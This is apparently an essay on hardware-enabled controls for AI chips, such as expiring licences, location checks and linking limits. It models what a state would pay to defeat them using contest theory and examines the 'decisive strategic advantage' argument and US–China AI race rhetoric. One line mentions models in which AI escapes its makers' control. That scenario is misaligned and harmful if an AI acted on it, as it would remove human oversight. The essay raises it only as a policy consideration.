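# Beliefs about decisive strategic advantage and what states will pay for AI compute

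## What a state might pay to unlock restricted AI chips

AI chips are processors built for the huge amount of arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Governments already try to keep these chips' computing power, or compute, away from rivals, mostly through export rules. Some researchers and legislators now want to build part of that control into the chips themselves. A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in mechanisms that restrict or report how its owner uses it.

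Suppose a state holds 100,000 governed chips in a data centre that no outsider can visit, and the chips run at full power only while a foreign regulator keeps renewing their permission. The state wants to run them at full power without it. It has engineers and laboratories, and nobody will take the chips away while it works on them. The designer of the restrictions cannot promise that the state will fail, but can hope that removing them would cost more than the unlocked chips are worth, so that the state doesn't try. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on engineering and partly on what the state believes the extra compute would do for it, which no engineer can measure.

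### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and for the most capable models this takes a great many chips that constantly exchange results. Running the finished model takes a little compute for each answer, which adds up across many users. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds less visible uses, such as running research experiments and producing artificial training data.

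O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, and that leading developers typically operate at a scale of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. IAPS cites a press report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Over several orders of magnitude, models trained with more compute have so far had better test results, though according to the essay nobody knows whether this will continue.

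Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three. The unit measures arithmetic speed but not how well the chips are connected. O'Gara and colleagues explain that, with current methods, training a frontier model requires very fast connections between chips. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents in one well-connected cluster can therefore handle training runs that the same number scattered in small lots cannot, although techniques for training across separate sites are improving.

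### How a designer might restrict them

Three kinds of restriction come up most often in the proposals. An expiring licence is a cryptographic key that lets a chip do a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets another key. A location check makes the chip respond to a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. A limit on linking caps how many other chips a chip can exchange data with at high speed, so its owner can run smaller jobs but cannot assemble a large training cluster.

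The owner's gain depends on which of these restrictions is defeated. Unlocked compute, the extra computing power the attacker gets, is easiest to see with a licence. If an unlicensed H100 still runs at a tenth of its speed, breaking the licence frees nine tenths of an H100-equivalent. Breaking a limit on linking adds no computing power, but it lets chips that could only do small jobs train a large model together, so the gain depends almost entirely on how much the owner wanted to train one. A location check that only reports leaves the chip running at full speed wherever it is. Defeating it hides where the chip is, and perhaps secures a continued supply from a seller who would otherwise have cut the buyer off.

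Little of this technology exists in finished form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. One of these is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip, and an expiring licence would need such a meter. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry it.

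American legislation has started with reporting requirements. The Chip Security Act, which passed its House committee in March 2026, would make the Department of Commerce set security requirements for exported AI chips. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a similar text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which accepts on-site audits, company attestations and location signals as security mechanisms. It specifies that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch or geofencing. The chip industry's association has called the act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could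 track its chips. Foster wants to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip at all. In 2025 he had already described to Reuters a plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A rule like that would create the kind of restriction that the state in the example might pay to remove.

### When breaking in does not pay

Designers of commercial hardware long ago gave up on perfect protection and instead try to make an attack cost more than a thief could gain from it. The card industry has published its reasoning for the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) starts from the premise that enough time and effort will defeat virtually any physical barrier. Many of its requirements therefore set a minimum score for the difficulty of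 an attack, based on the time, expertise and equipment the attacker would need. Its stated aim is to make fraud less likely and limit its consequences at an acceptable manufacturing cost, and the council accepts that some fraud will remain. The council has since published version 7.0.

The rule works for terminals because the thief's gain is small and well understood. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson report in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that a compromised terminal yields card details and PINs, which a fraudster can use to make fake cards and withdraw cash. Banks know what is in the accounts, set the withdrawal limits, and can cancel a card. But the study also shows that the other half of the comparison, the difficulty of the attack, can be misjudged. The researchers examined two popular terminals that had passed an official security evaluation and found that fraudsters with basic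 technical skills could get the data out of both.

For a stock of governed chips the comparison looks like this. Let F be the cost of finding a method that works, c the cost of applying it to one chip, N the number of chips, and B what the unlocked compute from the whole stock is worth to the owner. Breaking the restrictions pays when

F + c × N < B

Suppose the method costs $1 billion to find and $5,000 per chip to apply. Unlocking 100,000 chips would then cost $1.5 billion, or $15,000 each. That would be worthwhile for a state that values each unlocked chip at $50,000, but not for one that values each at $10,000. With a million chips, the cost would fall to $6,000 each, and both states would go ahead. A security rating for a single device, of the kind that suits a shop terminal, doesn't account for how many chips a state has or how much it values them.

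A more basic difference from the card business is that the designer of a governed chip has to guess at B. It depends on the plans and beliefs of a foreign government that has every reason to keep them secret, whereas a bank can calculate what a thief would gain because the money is its own. A bank can also tolerate some fraud, but a chip designer may not be able to tolerate even one successful attack if it comes from the state the restrictions were aimed at.

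Officials have focused mostly on the left-hand side of the inequality, the cost of breaking the restrictions. Huizenga's text would have the Secretary of Commerce estimate the expected cost of tampering with chips at scale, but not B, the value of the compute to whoever did the tampering. This section is about B and covers the cost of the break only for comparison.

### Value, price and budget

Compute's price, its value and the budget for it are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. The price is what a seller charges for a chip or for an hour's use of one. The value is the most a particular holder would give up to have the compute. The budget is money somebody has set aside or spent.

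Price is the only one of these that outsiders can usually observe, and it is a poor guide to the others. IAPS reports that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation, because demand far outstrips supply. Anyone who buys at that price presumably values the chip at least that much, but the sale does not show how much more they would have paid.

The attack budget is the most that a state would rationally spend on defeating the restrictions on a given stock of governed chips, whether or not any ministry has approved that amount. It can't exceed the value of the unlocked compute or the cost of getting the same compute another way, such as by smuggling, renting abroad, legal purchase or domestic production. A state that could rent equivalent compute for $1 billion has no good reason to spend $2 billion on an attack, however highly it values the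 compute. Actual spending may be much lower than the attack budget because the attack turned out to be cheap, or because the country has only so many people who can do the work. It may also be higher if officials misjudge. A small programme is therefore only weak evidence that a state places a low value on the compute, and a designer who assumes some budget for the attacker needs to specify whether that means the rational maximum or actual spending.

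States and firms also value compute differently. A firm pays for compute because it expects to earn the money back, or at least to persuade investors that it will. A state may also value compute for military strength, independence from a foreign supplier, or keeping a rival from gaining a lead. It may also worry less about being caught tampering than a firm, which could face its own courts and lose its supplier. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale of adversaries that runs from those who spend little and badly want to avoid exposure to those who will spend very large sums and are indifferent to it. A government working on its own territory could plausibly be at the high end of that scale.

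A state won't necessarily value compute more than a firm does. AI companies already bid for compute with very large hopes for AI, and a finance ministry that sees data centres as one kind of infrastructure among several might well decline to match their bids.

### Two beliefs about the same chips

Much of the variation in B comes from what a government believes about AI. On the winner-take-all view, the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a lead that the others cannot undo. In the strongest form of this view, that lead is a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Politicians often talk as if something like this were true. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would rule the world. Brian Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the Chip Security Act. According to the committee's *Chairman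 Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he told colleagues that the bill "is about winning the AI Arms Race".

The normal-technology view holds that AI, however capable, changes economies and militaries gradually through adoption, as electricity and computing did. On this view, a country that comes second loses something, perhaps a lot, but it can still buy, copy or develop most of what the leader has.

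Both views are separate from the question of whether compute is scarce. IAPS argues that compute is a strategic resource like oil, while others regard it as an abundant commodity that is futile to control. Oil gave the Allies a major advantage in the Second World War, but no country came to dominate the world by drilling for it first. A government could therefore fully accept the comparison and still hold the normal-technology view.

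On the normal-technology view, the 100,000 chips in the data centre are worth the research, services and military planning they would support in the few years before newer chips overtake them, but no more than it would cost to get that compute another way. On the winner-take-all view, they are also worth whatever they add to the state's chance of winning. If a state values victory at $10 trillion and thinks the chips raise its chance by one percentage point, that addition is worth $100 billion to it, or $1 million per chip, which is far more than the $15,000 per chip that the attack cost in the earlier example. If it thinks the chips raise its chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the addition is worth $1,000 per chip, and the attack is a waste of money unless the chips' ordinary uses justify it.

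## How a belief about AI becomes a price for extra compute

The last example did not specify how much 100,000 extra chips would raise a state's chance of winning. Economists have a standard formula for calculating each side's chance of winning a contest of this kind. Its inputs are each side's compute and a number for how much a lead in compute matters. Multiplying the increase in the state's chance of winning by the value of victory gives a price for the extra chips.

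The formula is too crude to estimate what a real government would pay, but it shows which beliefs change the price and in which direction. The direction isn't always what talk of an AI race would suggest.

### What a state thinks it can win

The prize, written V, is what a state thinks it gains by winning the AI contest rather than losing it. V can be small even if the state expects large benefits from AI, as long as it thinks most of them will reach it whoever builds the AI first.

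*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses an older model of AI races that captures this with a number from 0 to 1 called enmity. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster that destroys everything AI could have brought. If winning is worth $25 trillion to a state and the disaster would leave it with nothing, losing to the rival leaves it with $15 trillion. Its prize, the difference between winning and losing, is then $10 trillion. A state with the same hopes for AI but an enmity of 0.04, perhaps because it expects to buy the rival's products, has a prize of $1 trillion.

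A promise to share would also shrink the prize. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. In their model, if the winner gives away half, the gap between winning and losing halves, so a $10 trillion prize becomes $5 trillion. But the pledge has to be believable, and they acknowledge that a winner might gain enough power to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce it. The problem is worse between states, since no court could hold the winner of a decisive strategic advantage to its word.

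The worked example, which later sections reuse, assumes that V is $10 trillion. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis of export controls from a Washington think tank, describes strategic planners as thinking that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". If such a dynasty were worth $500 billion a year to that country, a century of it would be worth about $9.9 trillion when discounted at 5% a year, close to the assumed V. Discounted at 1% a year, it would be worth $31.5 trillion, so two officials who agree on everything about AI could disagree threefold about the value of the prize because they weigh the distant future differently.

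### From compute to a chance of winning

The formula is named after Gordon Tullock, an American law professor who studied what people spend competing for favours that governments hand out. A firm that lobbies harder than its rival is more likely to get the favour but can't be sure of it. In the AI version, a state with compute x faces a rival with compute y and wins with chance

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

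The exponent r, called the contest sharpness, measures how strongly a small lead in compute raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, compute makes no difference. At r = 1, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the chips, so a state with a third of the chips has a one-third chance. As r grows, the side with more chips wins more reliably, and in the limit it always wins. The race model that Bova and colleagues use is of this extreme kind, since the competitor with the top score wins outright.

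It is easier to see what extra compute does by looking at the odds of winning, p/(1 − p), which equal (x/y)^r. Ten per cent more compute multiplies the odds by 1.1^r, which is 1.1 at r = 1 and about 1.46 at r = 4. For small increases this works out to

rise in p ≈ r × p × (1 − p) × proportional increase in compute

and the value of the extra compute, W, is V times the rise. The term p × (1 − p) is largest when the two sides are level and shrinks towards zero for a state that is almost sure to win or almost sure to lose.

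Suppose a state has 2 million H100-equivalents, its rival has 10 million, and the state could gain another 10%, or 200,000, by unlocking governed chips. At r = 1, the state's chance rises from 2/12 to 2.2/12.2, or from 16.7% to 18.0%. The increase, calculated before rounding, is 1.37 percentage points, which at $10 trillion is worth about $137 billion. At r = 4, the chance rises from 0.160% to 0.234%, and the same chips are worth $7.4 billion. The table gives W for these two cases and some closer contests, calculated exactly rather than with the approximation.

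| Rival's compute | W at r = 1 | W at r = 2 | W at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (2 million) | $238 billion | $475 billion | $942 billion |
| Twice as large (4 million) | $215 billion | $322 billion | $250 billion |
| Five times as large (10 million) | $137 billion | $77 billion | $7.4 billion |

A sharper contest makes extra chips worth more to evenly matched rivals, because a small lead becomes a large advantage, but it makes them worth less to a distant follower. At r = 4, a follower whose odds start at 1 to 625 can improve them to about 1 to 427 with 10% more compute. That improves the odds by nearly half, but the follower's chance of winning is still only about 0.2%. The two effects roughly cancel when the rival is about twice as large.

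Race narratives, the public or official talk that presents AI as a contest one country must win, tend to raise people's estimates of both the prize, V, and the sharpness, r. If they lead the distant follower to believe that V is $100 trillion rather than $10 trillion and that r is 4 rather than 1, its valuation of the chips falls from $137 billion to $74 billion. The same change in beliefs would raise the valuation of a state level with its rival from $238 billion to $9.4 trillion.

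A follower is unlikely to be certain about r, however, and its doubt keeps the amount it would pay from falling so far. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that r = 1 and a 90% chance that r = 4, it should value the chips at about $20 billion, nearly three times what it would pay if it were sure that r = 4. It is plausible for a follower to be as far behind as the one in the example. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China would have 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one in numbers and more in computing power, since the American chips are faster.

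At an assumed $30,000 each, 200,000 H100-equivalents would cost $6 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $6 billion is less than two months of its spending at that rate. Every figure in the table is above $6 billion, the lowest only slightly. For a state facing an equal rival at r = 4, the chips would be worth their market price even if the prize were only $64 billion. A follower whose rival is five times larger would have to believe the prize was worth about $8.1 trillion for the chips to be worth that price.

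A state that accepts the winner-take-all view and isn't hopelessly behind will usually think chips are worth more than their market price. Even so, it wouldn't spend more on an attack than it would cost to get the same compute another way.

### Why a finite prize limits spending

Extra compute cannot raise the chance of winning above 100%, so W cannot exceed V. Contest theory gives tighter limits on what two rivals would spend in total if each takes the other's spending into account.

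Suppose each dollar buys either side the same amount of compute, and let s be a state's own spending. It wants V × p − s to be as large as possible, so it should keep adding dollars while each one adds more than a dollar's worth of winning chance. Using the approximation above, it stops when V × r × p × (1 − p) / s equals 1. Two identical states will end up level, with p at one half, and each will spend

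s = rV / 4

With a $10 trillion prize, each side spends $2.5 trillion at r = 1 and $5 trillion at r = 2. At r = 2 the two sides together spend as much as the prize is worth, so neither expects a net gain. Above r = 2 the formula no longer applies, because each side would be paying more than half the prize for an even chance of winning it, and either side would do better to spend nothing.

Economists model contests in which the highest spender always wins as all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays what they bid, including the losers. No fixed bid is safe, because a rival who foresaw it could bid a dollar more. When two bidders both value the prize at V, each one's best strategy is to pick a bid at random between zero and V. Together they spend V on average. Their combined bids sometimes exceed V, but neither bidder has a reason to bid more than V.

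How much a state should spend depends on its rival's beliefs as well as its own. Suppose the state values the prize at $10 trillion, its rival values it at only $1 trillion, and r = 1. In equilibrium, the state spends about $830 billion and the rival about $83 billion. If the rival also valued the prize at $10 trillion, the state would spend about three times as much.

These large sums are totals for the whole contest, including data centres, power stations and salaries as well as any attack on governed chips. They also describe players who plan their total spending in advance and keep within the rational limit, which a government may not do. In laboratory all-pay auctions, people frequently bid more in total than the prize is worth. In the dollar auction, for example, two people bid for a dollar and both pay what they bid. Someone who has bid 90 cents and been outbid at 95 can either lose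 the 90 cents or bid a full dollar, and raising looks better at that point and at every later one. A state that treats past spending as gone, and looks only at what the next $10 billion would add to its chances, could spend more than V in the same way.

### Whether a priceless prize means unlimited spending

Someone who thinks defeat would mean subjugation may object to the $10 trillion figure, because no sum of money compares with a nation's freedom. If V is infinite, then W is infinite for any chip that raises the chance of winning even slightly, and breaking a restriction on such a chip would be worth any cost.

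A lead doesn't become infinitely valuable just by lasting forever. At a 5% discount rate, $500 billion a year forever is worth $10 trillion, barely more than the same amount each year for a century. An argument for infinite value therefore has to claim that money and freedom can't be traded against each other. But "priceless" in that sense usually means that the owner would refuse any offer, which is different from how much the owner could pay. Parents who would not give up a child for any sum still can't pay a ransom larger than the money they can raise. Similarly, a state has limited tax revenue, electricity and chip engineers, however much it fears defeat.

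Even if the prize is infinite, the state shouldn't spend everything it has on the attack if other spending would do more to help it win. Suppose it can find $20 billion. Spending the money on breaking governed chips would raise its chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points, while spending it on recruiting researchers and building power stations would raise it by 2 points. Both plans have infinite value when V is infinite, but the state should clearly choose the second. It therefore has to compare the attack with its other options by how much each dollar raises its chance of winning. A government that believes the stakes are infinite could even reject an attack that a government with a finite V would fund.

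A related argument relies on very small probabilities. At r = 8, the follower's 200,000 extra chips would raise its chance of winning by about three in a million. With a $10 trillion prize, that increase is worth $29 million, or less than $150 per chip, so the attack looks pointless. But someone who thinks the stakes are ten thousand times higher would value the same increase at about $290 billion.

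The multiplication is correct, but nobody could know the chance that goes into it. At r = 4 the rise would be about 250 times larger, and no intelligence service could tell the government in advance which of the two contests it was in. Small effects that lower the chance of winning would matter just as much. The attack might ruin some of the chips or lead the supplier to stop selling, and the rival might hear of it and speed up. Any of these could easily lower the chance by more than three in a million. If the prize is infinite, the possible gain and the possible loss are both infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer.

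I think the finite version deserves to be taken more seriously than the infinite one.

A state that is level with its rival and believes the prize is worth $10 trillion and the contest is sharp values each unlocked chip at $4.7 million. This valuation does not depend on infinite payoffs or tiny probabilities.

### How much extra compute buys

All of this assumes that compute decides the contest. Better methods can also produce better models, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each.

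An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best. If a training run gets 40% of that, 200,000 well-connected H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about two weeks. The state in the example already has ten times as many, so it doesn't need the extra chips to train a model of that size. It may need them for the largest models. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that a statement about "most" models is consistent with Anthropic's most capable ones having used more compute.

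Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text before that stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so developers still need chips, but these scores show that how they use them matters a great deal.

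Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements fit together because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

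With the same researchers, 10% more compute would speed up progress by about 4.4%. If AI systems running on that compute also did the research labour, 10% more compute would add labour too, and would speed up progress by 10%.

People disagree about how much of the recent speed-up came from compute. METR, an outside evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that the company's models are getting better at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before, that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80% of it. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers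 become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so it is hard for outsiders to settle the question.

Methods are hard to separate from compute in any case, because some help much only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A state with few chips could know about such a method and get little from it.

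If compute matters less to the outcome, extra chips are worth less to a state level with its rival, but they can be worth more to a state far behind. Suppose the contest is over research progress, with a sharpness of 4, and progress depends on compute to the power 0.45. The sharpness with respect to compute is then 4 × 0.45, or 1.8. The value of the 200,000 chips falls from $942 billion to about $430 billion for the state level with its rival. For the follower whose rival is five times larger, it rises from $7.4 billion to about $92 billion, because a lead in chips no longer makes the rival's victory nearly certain.

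The price also depends on who has the better methods. If both sides learn a technique that doubles what each chip can do, the doubling cancels out of the formula and the price doesn't change. If a follower found a fivefold improvement and kept it secret, it would in effect catch up with the leader, and in a sharp contest extra chips would then be worth far more to it.

Nobody has measured r for a contest between states. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a rough comparison by modeling three competing AI companies. The model assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, and a company that halves the share of its compute going to research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Gan then calculates how much finishing earlier must matter for the companies to devote half their compute to research, which implies that each month's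 lead improves a company's odds of winning by nearly 8%. In the terms used here, that is a sharpness of about 0.4, at which the 200,000 chips would be worth about $90 billion to the distant follower and $100 billion to a state with an equal rival. But the model assumes the half share, and commercial leadership is a different prize from dominance over other states, so the estimate shows only that companies can race hard even in a fairly blunt contest.

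### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the chips' ordinary uses, which make up nearly all of their value on the normal-technology view. It also assumes that someone wins the prize and benefits from it, but some models, such as Gan's, include the possibility that AI escapes its makers' control. A later section covers that possibility.

The compute a state can concentrate in one laboratory may matter more than its national total. CSIS argues that China doesn't need to match American compute overall, only to concentrate enough for at least one of its laboratories to keep up, and that it could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time. If there is such a threshold, extra chips are worth a great deal to a state that they would carry across it, and little to one well below or comfortably above it. The contest formula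 gives a smooth curve, which doesn't show this jump in value. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, so compute that puts a state above the threshold this year may not be enough two years later.

The formula also treats the contest as a single event, although chips age and a state may have several chances to catch up. A government that expects the contest to be settled within two years should pay much more for chips now than one that expects a long competition, because in a long competition it can wait for newer chips.

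Perhaps the most serious omission is the rival's response. The prices in the table assume that the rival's compute stays fixed, but a rival with 10 million H100-equivalents could cancel the follower's gain by adding 10%, or a million chips, which would cost $30 billion at $30,000 each. If the rival also values the prize at $10 trillion, then at r = 1 it would lose $137 billion by doing nothing, so it should buy the chips. At r = 4 it would lose only $7.4 billion, so it should not buy them. The higher price therefore holds only if the follower can keep its purchase secret or the rival can't get more chips in time.

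## The case that the first state to advanced AI gains decisive power

The worked example assumed a $10 trillion prize and a sharp contest, and one argument would justify both assumptions. According to this argument, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can turn that lead into power that no rival could resist, and even a short lead might be enough. The argument began in philosophy and appeared in official documents about ten years later, though officials who use its language don't always accept its reasoning.

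### From a lead in AI to dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, a project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, could suppress all the others. He thought this depended largely on the speed of the takeoff, the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, but if it lasts decades, several probably will. According to a 2020 chapter summary of *Superintelligence*, a lead of months might give the first system enough time to deal with its competitors.

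A state can have this kind of advantage without using it. Some people think the United States had one, or nearly had one, between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. Others doubt that its few early bombs could have defeated the Soviet Union.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected statements by people who expect AI to bring dominance and reconstructed their reasoning. It goes roughly like this:

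1. One state builds AI that can do most of the work of AI research before its rivals do.
2. Its progress no longer depends on how many human experts it employs. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the state pulls further ahead.
3. The state puts its AI to work on weapons, cyberattacks and automated factories, and gets decades of military progress in a few years.
4. Its forces can now disarm any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, quickly and at little cost to itself.
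5. It uses this ability, or the threat of it, to stop all other advanced AI programmes, which makes its lead permanent.

A shorter version of the argument does not depend on AI research accelerating. If the first advanced systems were already good enough at hacking to shut down a rival's military, the leading state would not need to widen its lead to gain decisive power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that for this prediction to give a state a reason to race, the state must also think that its security depends on who gains the advantage and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people in every intellectual field.

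A planner can find each of the five steps likely and still doubt the conclusion. If they give each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, they should give the whole chain about 33%. But a 33% chance of a $10 trillion prize is worth $3.3 trillion, so the belief matters even with doubts of this size.

### Whether a lead survives faster progress

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that even a gradual takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, could produce a decisive advantage. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the reasoning. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has plausibly been enough to overpower everyone else. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. Leads of that length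 are fairly common today, so the front-runner might only have to keep its lead for a few years.

According to the review, Kokotajlo came to think this argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a follower discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, which is a three-year lead. If the follower speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 such ideas to stay three years ahead.

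The leader can maintain its lead through the takeoff if every project keeps its discoveries private. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, however, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time gap shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through the takeoff is then almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

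This correction weakens the case for a company more than the case for a state. Kokotajlo notes that Paul Christiano, a prominent critic of the original argument, agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. A government can also order its laboratories to stop publishing, which keeps more of the country's progress private. Kokotajlo's more recent policy roadmap, *AI 2040*, instead proposes that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, to prevent a race and delay superintelligence, according to a Lawfare podcast.

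### Aschenbrenner's appeal to governments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, addressed the argument to the American government in his book-length *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

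He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would matter as much as the coalition's lead of 20 or 30. He thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI research accelerates very quickly.

Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons, and a state that can still destroy the leading state's cities does not have to accept its terms. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He considers this likely but acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or what might slow progress. If he is wrong, a state could be far ahead in AI and still have to bargain with its rivals.

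He also thought China could compete, because it could already make adequate AI chips, built power stations much faster than the United States, and could steal American methods. He estimated that within a few years the American lead in methods might be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that China could eliminate that lead by theft.

Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. The fund gave him a reason to promote the thesis, but doesn't make it false. A later assessment of his forecasts, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected governments to tighten security as the stakes became clear, but they have instead made commercial deals and loosened export controls (discussed in a later section).

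### How race language became official

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its first recommendation. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urges Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI suppliers' products the top priority rating for defence orders. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

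The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". According to Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Lovely's main complaint is that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz himself thought in early 2025 that China's leaders wanted to lead in AI and use it to expand their power, but were mostly interested in particular applications and had other priorities too.

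The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, calls winning "imperative". But in the plan's introduction, the winner gets to set global AI standards and gains broad economic and military benefits. The United States could achieve all of that without being able to impose its will on China.

American politicians went further in June 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks feared China getting ahead "even a little". If they meant that literally, they were claiming that the contest is important and that even a small lead would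 make a large difference.

That September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump was trying to rename artificial intelligence throughout the federal government, so the name does not show that both governments had accepted Bostrom's premise. At the briefing on the summit, US officials said "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

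China's foreign ministry neither adopted the term nor objected to it. A spokesperson said that China respected the American choice and that AI's advancement was an ongoing process, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In July, Xi had spoken of AI's opportunities and governance challenges, according to Beijing Review's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). A leader would not normally describe a weapon of world conquest in those terms, though one who saw AI that way might not say so.

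### Telling belief from rhetoric

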